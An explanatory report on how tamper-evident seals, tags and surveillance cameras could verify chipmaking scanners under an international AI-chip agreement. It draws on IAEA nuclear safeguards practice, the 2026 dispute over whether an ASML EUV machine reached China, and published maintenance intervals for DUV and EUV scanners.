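# Tamper-evident seals and surveillance cameras on chipmaking equipment

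## What would seals and cameras have to prove in a chip fab?

Inspectors leave tamper-evident seals and surveillance cameras in another party's building to learn later what happened there. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, relies on many thousands of these devices, mostly on items that stay closed for months or years. An international agreement to limit AI chips, such as the one drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), might call for similar proof about lithography machines, which project chips' circuit patterns onto silicon. The parties would want to know that a declared machine was still in place, intact and being used as declared.

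A dispute that became public in June 2026 gives an idea of what people rely on today in place of such proof. Bloomberg reported that Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, had told the leadership of ASML, a Dutch manufacturer, he was concerned that one of its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines might have reached China. Only ASML makes these machines, which are needed for the most advanced chips, and the United States has blocked their export to China since 2019. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component, module or equipment made specially for one, as Shah, Dey and Peverieri reported in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*.

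Other American officials, speaking anonymously, made the narrower claim that they had evidence ASML had exported equipment specific to EUV machines, including gear for transporting them. According to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), they declined to provide documents because the information was sensitive, and they did not claim to have proof that a machine was operating in China.

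ASML defended itself with a document titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China", which it had prepared after an April meeting with Lutnick and circulated in Washington. The document lists 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 decommissioned ones, none of them in China. Silicon Canals' *ASML in Veldhoven ships each EUV lithography machine in roughly 250 crates* describes it as a list by location, and ASML told American officials that it knew exactly where all 340 machines were, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*. ASML said that EUV machines communicate with it continuously, so it would notice an interruption, abnormal behaviour or a lost connection, and that customers cannot move a machine without ASML because of the special handling it needs. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC once bought an EUV machine, but it is still in the Netherlands,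 according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*.

Outsiders can check very little of this. By early July the American officials had published nothing and had not given ASML the evidence it had repeatedly asked for. People who had heard the allegation in briefings described it to The Economist as "unverified" yet "not unfounded". The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told the magazine on 2 July that his government was not investigating. A day later, civil servants at the Dutch foreign ministry wrote of "rumours" in *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), a cover note on parliamentary questions. Press accounts of ASML's side give totals and describe the monitoring but include no connection records.

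ASML's argument works well for whole machines. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and is the size of a school bus. According to Silicon Canals, shipping one takes roughly 250 crates and several cargo aircraft, and installation then takes months. Many industry experts consider it highly unlikely that a complete machine went to China. The argument is weaker for components, which some experts think could have reached China through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. It is also weaker for the 26 decommissioned machines, which presumably no longer send a signal whose loss ASML could notice. Other governments would also have to trust the records of a company that American officials suspect, so parties to an agreement would probably want their own records.

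### Seals, tags and scanners

A seal shows whether somebody has opened a closure, but does not stop them from opening it. Anyone with pliers can cut a numbered wire loop through a hasp, but the loop is useful because it is hard to put back as it was. An electronic seal has its own power and records the time of every opening and closing. A tag is a mark, or a natural feature that an inspector has measured, that identifies one particular object and is hard to copy. Cameras record whatever passes through their field of view between inspections.

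Together these devices maintain what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets an inspector rely on an earlier check without repeating it. An inspector who has checked a container's contents and sealed its lid does not need to look inside again as long as the seal is intact and the lid is the only way in. If the seal is broken, the inspector checks the records of the host, meaning the inspected state and the company that runs the plant. If the host reported the opening and the records support it, it is a declared opening. If nobody can account for a broken seal, a recorded opening or a gap in the record after that check, it is an unexplained opening.

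Because the devices are in the host's building, both sides need assurances about them. The inspector needs to know that a device is genuine and unaltered and that its data are true, which is called authentication. The host needs certification that the device is safe and collects only what both sides agreed to.

A fab is a factory that makes chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. Production takes place in a cleanroom, where filters keep the air almost free of dust, because one particle can spoil a circuit. There, a lithography machine called a scanner projects a pattern from a plate, called a mask, onto the wafer. The wafer returns to be patterned for one layer after another.

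In an EUV scanner, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into a plasma that emits light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off extremely smooth mirrors. Older scanners use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength and is easier to handle. An AI agreement could hardly leave these scanners out, because Chinese engineers have used them to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI chips, by exposing each wafer several times. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives an estimate of more than 300 DUV machines in Chinese fabs. ASML's June 2026 count did not cover these machines. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would stop ASML from servicing scanners in China, which would presumably end its engineers' regular visits.

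Unlike a sealed nuclear container, both kinds of scanner have to be opened for maintenance. Engineers replace whole units, or modules, such as parts of the light source.

### Four claims about one machine

A host could make four separate claims about a scanner: that it is the declared machine, that it is still in place, that it is switched off, or that it is running only as declared. A seal or camera that supports one claim can be useless for another.

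A tag can show that a scanner is the same one an inspector examined earlier. The inspector can mark the scanner's frame, or measure some feature of the metal that nobody could reproduce, and compare it at the next visit. However, the tag identifies only the piece that carries it, and an EUV scanner has about 100,000 components, many of them in modules that engineers exchange. A seal can hold the tag in place or show that nobody has opened the covers since the inspection. It cannot show what was behind the covers when the inspector closed them, so even a perfect seal would not reveal a mistake in the first inspection. A camera alone is poor at identifying a scanner, since two scanners of the same model look alike, but it can show that nobody has swapped one for another, provided that its record has no gaps.

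A tag shows that a machine is present only on the days when someone reads it. An inspector who finds it in January and again in June has to rule out a journey in between by other means. Such a journey is hard to imagine for a complete EUV scanner, because the host would have to take down 180 tonnes of equipment, fly it abroad, use it there and reinstall it before the next visit. A seal can show presence if it joins the machine to something immovable, such as the floor, because the machine can't then be moved while the seal stays intact. A seal on one of the machine's own doors can't show this, since it would move with the machine. Cameras give the fullest record of presence, as long as they cover the scanner and the ways out of the room. If a blocked lens or a power failure interrupts that record, the inspector has to go back and read the tag.

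The claim that a scanner is switched off comes closest to what nuclear inspectors already verify. One seal could hold the main power switch in the off position and another could close the port where wafers enter, and both could stay on for as long as the machine was idle. But each seal guards only one route, so a second power supply or an overlooked port would bypass it. A camera can show that no wafers arrived and that nobody worked at the machine, but it cannot show whether there is light inside a closed housing. A tag identifies the machine but does not show whether it is idle.

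Proving that a scanner runs only as declared is much harder, and how hard depends on the declaration. If the host has promised to stay below a certain number of wafers a month, a camera watching the carriers come and go could produce a rough count. The inspector would have to correct that count for the many times each wafer returns to the scanner, including the extra passes needed for the DUV method's multiple exposures. If the host has promised to make phone chips and no AI chips, watching the scanner would reveal almost nothing, because it prints whatever pattern is on the mask. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some of the same processes produce both kinds of chip, and propose identifying AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits specialised for matrix multiplication. But a manufacturer adds the memory during packaging, after the scanner has finished, and the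 circuits are visible only in the chip's design, which its owner has strong reasons to keep secret. Tags could identify a set of approved masks if the host let an inspector examine the masks first.

Seals contribute least to this fourth claim. Wafers enter and leave a working scanner through ports that have to stay usable, so an intact seal on the covers shows only that nobody reached the parts behind them. A broken seal shows that somebody probably did, but not whether that person cleaned a mirror, altered the machine or took a module. An electronic seal also records when the cover was opened and for how long, which an inspector can compare with the maintenance log, but it does not record what work was done.

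All four claims concern machines that the host has declared. Seals and cameras on a declared scanner do not reveal an undeclared one, which could plausibly exist. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. The Chinese government's target for working chips was 2028, which most industry experts thought unrealistic, according to The Economist.

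### What proposals for AI agreements contain

Researchers who have written about verifying AI agreements tend to see fabs as a good place to monitor, mainly because there are so few. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the number of fabs that make the most advanced AI chips at fewer than 20. They add that the supply chain is narrow enough to track critical items such as EUV machines, which would likely make it feasible to prevent covert chip production for years. For the fabs themselves, they propose human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. The inspectors would check that a plant has the capacity it claims, builds the agreed safeguards into its chips, and does not make or distribute chips without authorisation.

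Scher and Thiergart go into more detail about data centres. There, inspectors would probably install their own cameras to confirm that nobody removes, adds or modifies chips, and the chips could carry tamper-evident seals or packaging. Any such device would have to meet a demanding standard, because they assume that a state may spend billions of dollars to get round the verification.

The draft agreement of November 2025 is more specific about the parties' obligations. Several provisions of its Article VI, on chip production, would require the kind of evidence the four claims call for. Parties may transfer AI chipmaking equipment to each other only if an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, agrees by consensus. Enforcing this rule requires knowing where the equipment is. The council may also cap yearly production of AI chips, and enforcing a cap requires knowing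 how much the machines run. Where monitoring is not feasible, AI chip production has to stop, and the other parties would want proof that it had. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest EUV machines as one of the first inputs to monitor, but they leave the methods to an annex that has not yet been written.

They draw the nuclear comparison mostly for data centres. In their commentary on Article VII, which covers the use of chips, they cite the IAEA's figures of more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities and over 1,400 surveillance cameras. For chip production, they point to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which inspectors watched the perimeter and gates of former missile plants, and to the IAEA's guidelines for designing facilities that are easy to inspect. They concede that chip production is more complicated, because the outside of a chip reveals little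 about what it can do.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also focuses on data centres. It judges that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme it outlines combines purpose-built verification hardware in data centres with a separate data centre that all sides have checked. The report argues that chips suit this approach because verifiable controls are easier to place on a physical asset than on data or algorithms. The same reasoning would apply to a scanner, which is far larger than a chip and exists in far smaller numbers.

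Neither Scher and Thiergart's entry on fabs nor the draft agreement's article on chip production includes a design for sealing a scanner. A design would have to list the covers to be sealed and specify what the inspector does each time an engineer needs to open one.

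## How do the IAEA's seals and cameras work?

IAEA inspectors use detailed procedures of this kind on a large scale at nuclear plants. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the newest annual figures, from a video that the agency showed at the opening. In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras. An IAEA fact sheet lists 26,000 seals and 1,376 cameras for 2023, and the agency reported 27,900 seals for 2021. The number of seals therefore fell by roughly one-seventh in four years, while the number of cameras has hardly changed since 2023. For 2024, the IAEA reported more than 3,000 verifications in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Scher and colleagues cite undated figures in the same range.

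These figures count the seals that inspectors checked during a year, not the number in place. Inspectors made 3,136 field verifications in 2023, checking an average of about eight seals per visit. The cameras and seals are part of a much larger stock of equipment. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), its safeguards department had about 55,600 active items on its register in mid-2025, which had cost more than €259 million.

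Inspectors put seals on nuclear material, on equipment critical to a facility, and on the IAEA's own instruments, including the cameras. A scanner would be most like the critical equipment, but most of what follows is about containers of nuclear material, because the methods work best on them.

### The metal cap seal and its replacement

The IAEA's best-known seal is about the size of a coin. It dates from 1966, when the agency began using a seal from the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service. According to Richter's *Containment and Surveillance*, a survey of the devices and their history, Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States later developed a way to solder the seal to make tampering harder.

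Each seal is identified by marks on its inside. Before an inspector takes a seal into the field, staff at headquarters in Vienna scratch its inner surfaces, melt solder onto them and photograph the result, which is different every time. Heidi Smartt of Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory that develops such devices, described this step to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. At the plant, the inspector loops a multistranded wire around whatever must stay closed, for instance through the hasp of a lid, runs the wire between the seal's metal base and copper cap, and snaps the two together.

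When the inspector returns, months or years later, they first check the wire and the container, because somebody could have cut the wire or opened the container from the back without touching the seal. If both look sound, according to the IAEA, the inspector cuts the wire, takes the seal and wire back to Vienna, and leaves a new seal in place. Staff at headquarters open the old seal and compare its inner surfaces with the photograph. A host who replaced the original with a copy could have stamped the right number on it, but the scratches and solder would not match.

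The materials cost about a dollar, but the labour costs far more, because examining the returned seals occupies about two staff, who feel and study the metal for anything suspicious. Smartt called this relatively subjective. Nobody knows for certain whether a seal is genuine until it reaches Vienna, and by then the inspector has left the plant. The wire may also be a weak point. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a training overview, mentions research into an instrument that would detect attempts to cut and splice the wire.

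The IAEA is now replacing this seal with the field verifiable passive seal, which inspectors can check on the spot. "Passive" means that it needs no power. The new seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, a tough plastic, and each part has a unique pattern etched into its surface. The inspector closes the seal without tools, takes three reference photographs with a handheld reader that has a special lens and light, and enters the seal's location. At the next visit, the inspector photographs the seal again and compares the two sets of pictures. The reader also records who attached and checked the seal and when, which inspectors previously tracked by hand. The IAEA planned to expand the new seal's use from 2023, and in mid-2025 it was still phasing the seal in.

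Faster checking would help in a fab, but a passive seal still cannot show when or how often somebody opened a closure. It works only until the first opening, so every maintenance job behind a sealed cover on a scanner would use up a seal.

### The COBRA seal

The COBRA seal is also passive, but it uses a cable of many thin optical fibres instead of the wire. The inspector passes the cable round the closure and fixes both ends in the body of the seal. As the body closes, a blade cuts some of the fibres at random. When the inspector shines a light through the cable, the cut fibres transmit less light than the others, producing a pattern of bright and dark points unique to that seal. The inspector photographs the pattern, then photographs it again at each later visit to compare the images.

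Inspectors use the same pattern to identify the seal and to check that the loop is intact. A replacement seal would have different fibres cut, so its pattern would not match. Anyone who cut the cable elsewhere to open the closure would have to rejoin it with every fibre lined up as before, which is much harder than splicing a wire.

A COBRA seal costs about a hundred dollars, takes longer to install than a wire seal and is sensitive to radiation. According to the IAEA's Bulletin of June 2016, inspectors used about 2,000 a year, typically together with metal cap seals to improve reliability. Using both helps because they have different weaknesses. A forger would have to copy both the scratches on the metal seal and the COBRA seal's pattern of light, and if an accident damages one seal, the other may still show that the closure stayed shut.

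### Electronic seals

The IAEA has for years used the electronic optical sealing system, in which a loop of optical fibre runs from an electronic unit, around the closure and back. The unit sends a pulse of light through the fibre at short intervals to check that the loop is closed. It records the date, time and duration of every opening in an encrypted memory, which an inspector can read on site or remotely.

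That memory's capacity matters for anything people open often. VACOSS, an earlier electronic seal developed by the German research centre at Jülich, could store only ten events and ran for 18 months on its batteries. The IAEA began to retire it in 2006. In its 1998 requirements for a successor, the agency had asked for 1,000 time-stamped events, a loop of up to 100 metres and more than two years of battery life with one reading a day. Even if each opening and each closing took a separate entry, 1,000 entries would cover almost 500 openings between visits, less the space the seal needs to report on its own condition. The electronic optical sealing system has a three-year battery in an outer compartment, so a technician can do simple repairs without disturbing the parts that matter for security.

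These seals cost up to a few thousand dollars each. *Material Sealing and Monitoring* (Hymel, 2014), also from Sandia, notes that they also need a system for reading them and may need periodic maintenance. But if a seal has a connection, an inspector can learn of an opening soon after it happens. The IAEA has begun replacing the electronic optical sealing system with a newer model, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal. By mid-2025 it had installed this seal at eight facilities in four states and finished designing a wireless version.

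The IAEA lets plant operators and national authorities attach and detach its electronic seals when no inspector is present, which is the seals' most useful feature for scanners. An engineer in a fab could therefore open a sealed cover at any hour without waiting for an inspector. The seal records every time it is attached or detached, and inspectors later compare the record with the activities that the operator declared.

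However, the seal records only whether its loop is open or closed, not what the loop is fastened around. A dishonest operator could remove the loop from the closure it was securing, close it again around nothing and leave it hanging on the wall. The record would show one short opening, then months in which the loop stayed closed. The inspector therefore also needs a picture showing that the loop was put back in the right place.

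### The surveillance camera

The IAEA's cameras take still pictures and store them for an inspector to review. They can take a picture on a timer, when the scene changes, or when another device, such as a radiation detector or an electronic seal, sends a signal.

Sandia's rule for a camera on a timer is that the interval between pictures must be shorter than the fastest possible removal of the material. Inspectors also need two pictures of a moving object to tell which way it went. Suppose a crane crew needs at least 20 minutes to lift a container and take it out of the room. A picture every 19 minutes would show the container moving at least once, but only an interval of ten minutes or less guarantees two pictures. Small objects need much shorter intervals. If a technician could take a part from an open machine and put it in a bag within 30 seconds, the camera would have to take a picture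 every 15 seconds, or 5,760 a day.

Limited storage once made such intervals impossible. The IAEA's Minolta film cameras of the 1970s held up to 7,200 frames, enough for 50 days at one picture every ten minutes. Video and then digital cameras removed that limit. By mid-2025 the agency had almost finished moving to its current generation of cameras, which uses components called DCM-C5 and DCM-A1. Sandia's overview, written before the change, lists the new system's expected advantages: colour pictures, better indication of tampering, the ability to pan and zoom, and four separate channels with their own triggers and intervals. One channel could take a picture every ten minutes while another took one only when a seal sent a signal. Separate channels also allow two inspectorates to share a camera and keep their data separate.

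A unit next to the camera stores the pictures and signs them cryptographically, and its housing shows signs of any tampering. Richter explains that the unit has backup power, so it can keep recording if the plant's mains supply or the central computer fails. An inspector can collect the pictures during a visit, or the system can encrypt them and send them to an IAEA office. In 2023 the agency monitored 165 facilities by remote transmission. The remote connection saves journeys and shows when a device is deteriorating, so that a technician can repair it before it fails.

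Afterwards an inspector has to compare the pictures with what the operator declared. A camera that takes a picture every ten minutes produces about 13,000 in three months, most of them nearly identical if the room is quiet. According to Richter, recording only when the scene changes can reduce the number by a factor of up to 20, to about 650. The reduction is smaller in busier rooms. In about 1981, Sandia built a machine that went through surveillance film and copied only the changed scenes to a video disc. It was useful for areas with hardly any activity, but film from busier areas often filled the disc and stopped the review.

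Software has improved a great deal since then. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised deep-learning image analysis at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan, and it reported that inspectors were spending substantially less time on review. Such software would have to process more activity in a cleanroom, where people and wafers move constantly, than in a fuel store.

Between July 2024 and June 2025, the IAEA's digital cameras, electronic seals and other unattended instruments exceeded 99.9% availability. The agency calculates availability from the number of failures per use, so this means fewer than one failure per thousand uses. The figure does not measure how much of the time inspectors had a clear view, and a working camera blocked by crates would presumably not count as a failure.

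### Why inspectors combine seals with cameras

A seal covers one closure all the time, whereas a camera covers a whole room but only when it takes a picture, so each can fill gaps in the other's record. If somebody switches off the lights, an intact seal still shows that the lid stayed on, and if a seal breaks, the pictures may show that a forklift hit it.

Two devices are also less likely to fail together than one device is to fail alone, if they fail for different reasons. If a seal and a camera each failed independently once in a thousand uses, both would fail in about one use in a million. In practice the risk is higher, because the same event, such as a fire, could destroy both. Between July 2024 and June 2025, the IAEA approved a dual system of containment and surveillance, the trade's term for seals and cameras, for a dry storage facility in Brazil.

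Electronic seals can exchange signals with cameras. Richter describes systems that store pictures only when somebody attaches a seal to a fuel container or detaches it, so the inspector receives a short series of pictures for each opening. This has already allowed operators to take over part of the inspectors' work by sealing transport and storage containers for spent fuel themselves, in front of a camera linked to the electronic seal.

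Suppose the operator declares that workers will open a container between nine and noon. They detach the seal's loop at 9:04, which triggers the camera, and the pictures show them lifting the lid, doing the declared work and putting the lid back. At 11:27 they close the loop around the lid in full view of the camera. The inspector, who may be in another country, later checks that the declaration, the times in the seal's memory and the pictures agree. If they do, this is a declared opening, and the IAEA maintains continuity of knowledge even though no inspector was there. If the memory also contains an opening at 2:15 the next morning, the host has to account for it.

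Camera surveillance works well when the pictures are easy to interpret. A camera can show whether workers lifted a fuel assembly, a long bundle of fuel rods, out of a container. It would show less of what an engineer did while leaning into an open scanner for two hours, because the engineer's back would hide most of the work.

The container can also undermine both devices. According to Sandia, it is as important as the seal that closes it, but in 2013 it still received too little attention. The inspector does not own the containers, which the plant chooses to suit its own needs, but has to make sure that they have no hidden way in. One method uses eddy currents, small electric currents that a changing magnetic field produces in metal, to record a signature of the container and especially of its welds. Cutting, drilling or re-welding would change the signature. A scanner's housing would probably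 be harder to verify than a steel container, since it has many panels as well as openings for wafers, cables and pipes.

### An ordinary case: a store for spent fuel

The devices work best on spent fuel. After fuel assemblies come out of a reactor, operators cool them in a pond of water. They may later load the assemblies into a cask, a thick-walled container that can stand in a storage hall for decades. The fuel contains plutonium, so inspectors want to be sure that nobody removes it.

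While the assemblies are in the pond, an inspector can verify them directly. The operator then loads them into the cask under a camera, closes the lid and attaches the seals, and a crane moves the cask to its place in the hall. After that, the cask should be left mostly undisturbed. Richter notes that operators do not intend to open such casks even for a regular inventory. Any opening would therefore stand out in an electronic seal's memory, and a passive seal can stay in place for years because nobody has a routine reason to break it.

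The objects are also large and slow to move. A loaded cask can weigh more than 100 tonnes, so a thief would need a crane, a heavy vehicle and plenty of time, and a camera could record the removal even with a fairly long interval between pictures. Sandia considers cameras most effective in storage areas because operators do relatively little there that an inspector could mistake for a removal. Richter similarly lists cameras as suitable for most kinds of fuel handling, and seals, usually together with cameras, for most kinds of storage.

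Since the casks stand still, inspectors can also monitor the space around them. The IAEA's laser curtain detects anything that enters a defined area and can replace separate seals on every cask. By the end of 2024 the agency had installed it at five facilities in four states. If a container is welded shut, inspectors can scan the weld with a laser when the container goes into service and compare a later scan with the first. They used this method on dry storage casks in Canada in 2024. Both techniques would be much less useful if people had to enter the area every day or remake the closure after each repair.

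The IAEA can keep a store with little activity under observation even when inspectors have trouble reaching it. In 2022, Ukraine suspended transfers of spent fuel from three of its nuclear power plants to a central dry store at Chornobyl because of the war. It has since resumed them, and the IAEA relies on unattended instruments at the store that send their data out of the facility. The agency says such equipment has helped maintain continuity of knowledge in Ukraine, where the war has affected inspectors' access.

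A broken seal or an unexplained gap in a camera's record does not prove that the host has taken anything. Richter stresses that seals and cameras can only indicate a possible diversion, and that they complement the accounting of nuclear material, which rests on measurement. Inspectors therefore check the seals first and then, if necessary, the material. Kelly reported in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, described the first goal of any new visit to Iran as checking whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any material was missing.

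If a seal or camera fails at a spent fuel pond, inspectors can measure the fuel again, so the failure adds work but need not leave a permanent gap in what they know. Spent fuel under water gives off a faint blue glow, called Cherenkov light, which inspectors can examine from above with a viewing device. The IAEA now has a partly autonomous robot for this work, which shortens the time that staff have to spend near the radiation. The agency has authorised the robot to check for partial defects, meaning cases in which somebody has removed some of the fuel from an assembly.

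The fuel is much harder to remeasure once it is in a thick-walled cask. Richter describes such material as hard to reach or even inaccessible, so he expects seals and cameras to matter more. Inspectors therefore have good reason to use two independent systems, because if one failed, they would not have to open the cask or bring it back to a pond.

Relying on seals and cameras also reduces certainty. The IAEA used to aim for a numerical probability that it would detect a diversion, but it can calculate one only where it regularly measures the stock and flow of material, not from seals and cameras alone. An agreement that used them to monitor scanners would therefore have to rely on the inspectors' judgement. After an unexplained opening, the nearest equivalent to remeasuring the material would be to repeat the first inspection, with the covers off and the machine out of production.

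## How often is a lithography scanner opened?

Engineers open a scanner at least several times a year, whereas a cask of spent fuel may stay closed for decades. They open some covers more often than others. Published figures suggest that they replace parts in an EUV scanner's light source every three weeks to three months, and that a DUV scanner's laser needs service every seven to eleven months. The cover over the lenses or mirrors that project the pattern probably stays closed for years. Manufacturers have published much more about light sources than about the rest of the machine, and most of their figures date from 2017 to 2021.

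### Inside an immersion DUV scanner

The most capable DUV machines are immersion scanners, which print finer features by keeping a thin layer of purified water between the last lens and the wafer. They use 193-nanometre light from an argon fluoride laser. The laser sits in its own cabinet, beside the scanner or on the floor below, and an enclosed tube carries the beam to the scanner. There, a set of optics called the illuminator shapes the beam and sends it through the mask, also called a reticle. A reticle stage moves the mask back and forth while the projection lens underneath shrinks the pattern onto the wafer.

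The wafer lies on a moving wafer stage. ASML's product page *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* describes a scanner with two stages, which lets it measure one wafer while it exposes another. The immersion hood surrounds the bottom of the lens and holds the water in place as the wafer moves quickly past. Robots bring in wafers and masks through ports. Outer panels enclose the machine and keep the air inside clean and at a steady temperature. Cabinets with electronics, pumps and cooling equipment stand nearby or on the floor below.

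### Servicing the laser and the immersion parts

The laser has the best-documented service interval of any part of a DUV scanner. Electrical discharges between two electrodes in its chamber produce up to 6,000 pulses of light a second. The discharges wear down the electrodes, so engineers periodically replace the whole chamber and some of the optics. According to Cymer (2017), an ASML company that makes these lasers, its earlier models needed service every 30 billion pulses, or every seven to eight months in a busy fab. A redesigned chamber extended the interval to 40 billion pulses, which would be about nine to eleven months at the same rate of use.

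Cymer also replaces several parts in one service event. This means fewer openings, but engineers do more work behind the covers each time, which makes each opening harder to follow on camera. The work takes place at the laser's own cabinet, so the scanner's covers can presumably stay on.

Manufacturers count pulses because wear depends on use. SEMI, the association that sets standards for chipmaking equipment, has added pulse counts to the measures in its reliability standard, according to SEMI's *E-RAMP Standard Updated*. A laser firing 6,000 times a second without a break would reach thirty billion pulses in 58 days, so one that needs service after seven or eight months has been firing about a quarter of the time. An inspector who could read the pulse counter would know roughly when to expect the next opening. If a laser needed service much earlier than the declared production implied,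 the inspector would have reason to ask why.

Cymer's competitor Gigaphoton reports longer lifetimes for individual parts. *Next-generation ArF laser technologies for multiple-patterning immersion lithography supporting leading edge processes*, a conference paper on its lasers, describes an increase from 60 to 70 billion pulses for the chamber and from 60 to 110 billion for the module that narrows the laser's range of wavelengths. At the rate of use Cymer describes, the new chamber would last 16 to 19 months and the module more than two years, but engineers may open the cabinet sooner to service other parts. Electronics360 reports Gigaphoton's claim that the new laser halves service downtime.

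Immersion scanners in China need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does this work on site, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a policy report by Fedasiuk and Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. This figure is for complete machines and is close to Cymer's older interval, but the report does not list the parts that engineers service. If ASML's engineers do the work, its service reports would give an inspector a second record of openings, one that the host does not write.

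The immersion parts probably need attention more often, because water and particles can reach them with every wafer. Nikon's *NSR Maintenance Streamlined With New WT Cleaning System* says that cleaning a contaminated wafer table (the surface that carries the wafer) by hand could take up to two hours. For an older generation of its scanners, Nikon developed a device that automatically cleans the wafer holder in place. Such devices reduce both openings and downtime. Public figures on how often fabs remove or clean the immersion hood are hard to find, but as a rough guess, engineers reach into this part of the machine between once a week and once a month.

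Routine work does not always have a fixed date either. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* describes a maintenance scheduler that uses the scanner's idle time for required routine maintenance. Some of this work may be automatic and need no opening. But when an engineer has to open a cover, the host might know the time only shortly beforehand, so an agreement that required a week's notice for every opening would reduce production time.

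### An EUV scanner on two floors

An EUV scanner needs a much larger light source, which extends through the cleanroom floor. It uses a carbon dioxide laser of more than 20 kilowatts. Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues (2017) explain in *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* that fabs typically install this laser in the sub-fab, the level below the cleanroom, together with its power generators and heat exchangers. Mirrors guide the beam up through the floor to the scanner. A visitor to ASML's factory in 2019, writing for EUV Litho, which organises workshops on the technology, found the laser modules much larger than the scanner. An inspector would therefore have to place seals and cameras on both floors.

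The laser and its beam path are normally fully enclosed and have interlocks, safety switches that stop the laser when somebody opens a panel, so the machine already detects some openings. However, the interlocks belong to the host, whose engineers may know how to override them for maintenance. An inspector could therefore use the interlock record only as a supplement.

Upstairs, the beam enters a vacuum vessel and hits droplets of molten tin, turning them into plasma. A droplet generator melts the tin and pushes it through a nozzle to make droplets about 30 micrometres across. A curved mirror, the collector, focuses light from the plasma through a small opening into the main part of the scanner. There the light passes through an illuminator, a reticle stage, projection optics and a wafer stage, as in a DUV machine, except that mirrors replace the lenses and everything is in a vacuum. Wafers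 enter through small chambers that the machine pumps out to preserve the vacuum.

Even the best of these mirrors reflect about 67% of the light. In an example from Fomenkov and colleagues, the light reflects ten times between the source and the wafer, and about 2% of it remains. A fab can't let a dirty collector waste much more of it, so the source needs a lot of maintenance.

The removal of a scanner's outer panels is a poor guide to what engineers do inside. On the factory tour, EUV Litho's visitor saw a scanner operating with its side panels off, so removing a panel need not interrupt the vacuum or give access to the parts inside the vacuum vessel. A seal on a door of the vessel would record fewer but more important openings than a seal on a panel, which would record many that did not matter.

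### Tin droplets and the collector mirror

Most fabs began mass production with the NXE:3400B EUV scanner. Jones (2020), in *SPIE 2020*, reported from ASML's conference talks that the scanner's droplet generator and collector caused more lost time than any other part of the source. The generator has to heat, filter and pressurise tin without interruption. The collector is a mirror that faces the plasma, and tin settles on it. Hydrogen flowing through the vessel slows the tin and turns some of it into a gas that pumps can remove, but the mirror still gradually loses reflectivity.

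Fomenkov (2019), in *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*, reported that swapping the collector took 120 hours on the NXE:3300B, 50 hours on the NXE:3350B and 28 hours on the NXE:3400B. It took less than eight hours on the NXE:3400C, which ASML was then starting to ship. ASML had redesigned the vessel with one door for swapping the collector and another for servicing the rest. On earlier models, according to EUV Litho, engineers had to take apart a large section of the scanner to reach the collector. A collector swap could therefore have broken many seals on an older machine but might break only one on the NXE:3400C.

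A fab replaces the collector when the loss of light costs more than the downtime. *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, Chen's forum post about an ASML talk, reports that collectors lost 10% of their reflectivity over 200 billion pulses. The source fires 50,000 pulses a second but pauses while the scanner moves between exposures and changes wafers. If it fires 60% of the time, which Fomenkov and colleagues call typical, 200 billion pulses take about 77 days. A fab that accepted a 10% loss would replace the collector four or five times a year, and one that accepted 20% would do so two or three times, if the mirror kept deteriorating at the same rate. Both numbers are estimates, since each fab sets its own limit.

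Published lifetimes for the droplet generator differ by a factor of two, even for the same year. In November 2019, Fomenkov gave an average runtime in the field of more than 700 hours, or about a month. SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry, reported a lifetime of 1,000 hours at the end of 2018 and an expected 1,500 hours by late 2019. An EUV Litho summary from 2019 also gives 1,500 hours, up from 80 hours in 2013, with 4,000 hours expected by the following year. The higher figures may describe the newest design, while the field average would include older units and early failures.

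Refilling the generator with tin used to require a separate stop, because engineers had to let air into the vessel. The NXE:3400C accepts solid bars of tin while the vessel stays under vacuum. Engineers still have to replace worn parts of the generator, which presumably requires opening the vessel.

A rough estimate from these figures is that engineers open the source vessel eight to 17 times a year. That includes about six to 12 droplet generator replacements, if each generator lasts 700 to 1,500 hours, and two to five collector swaps. With a generator that lasted 4,000 hours, the total would be four to seven. Engineers could open the vessel less often by doing both jobs at once, but unexpected faults would add openings.

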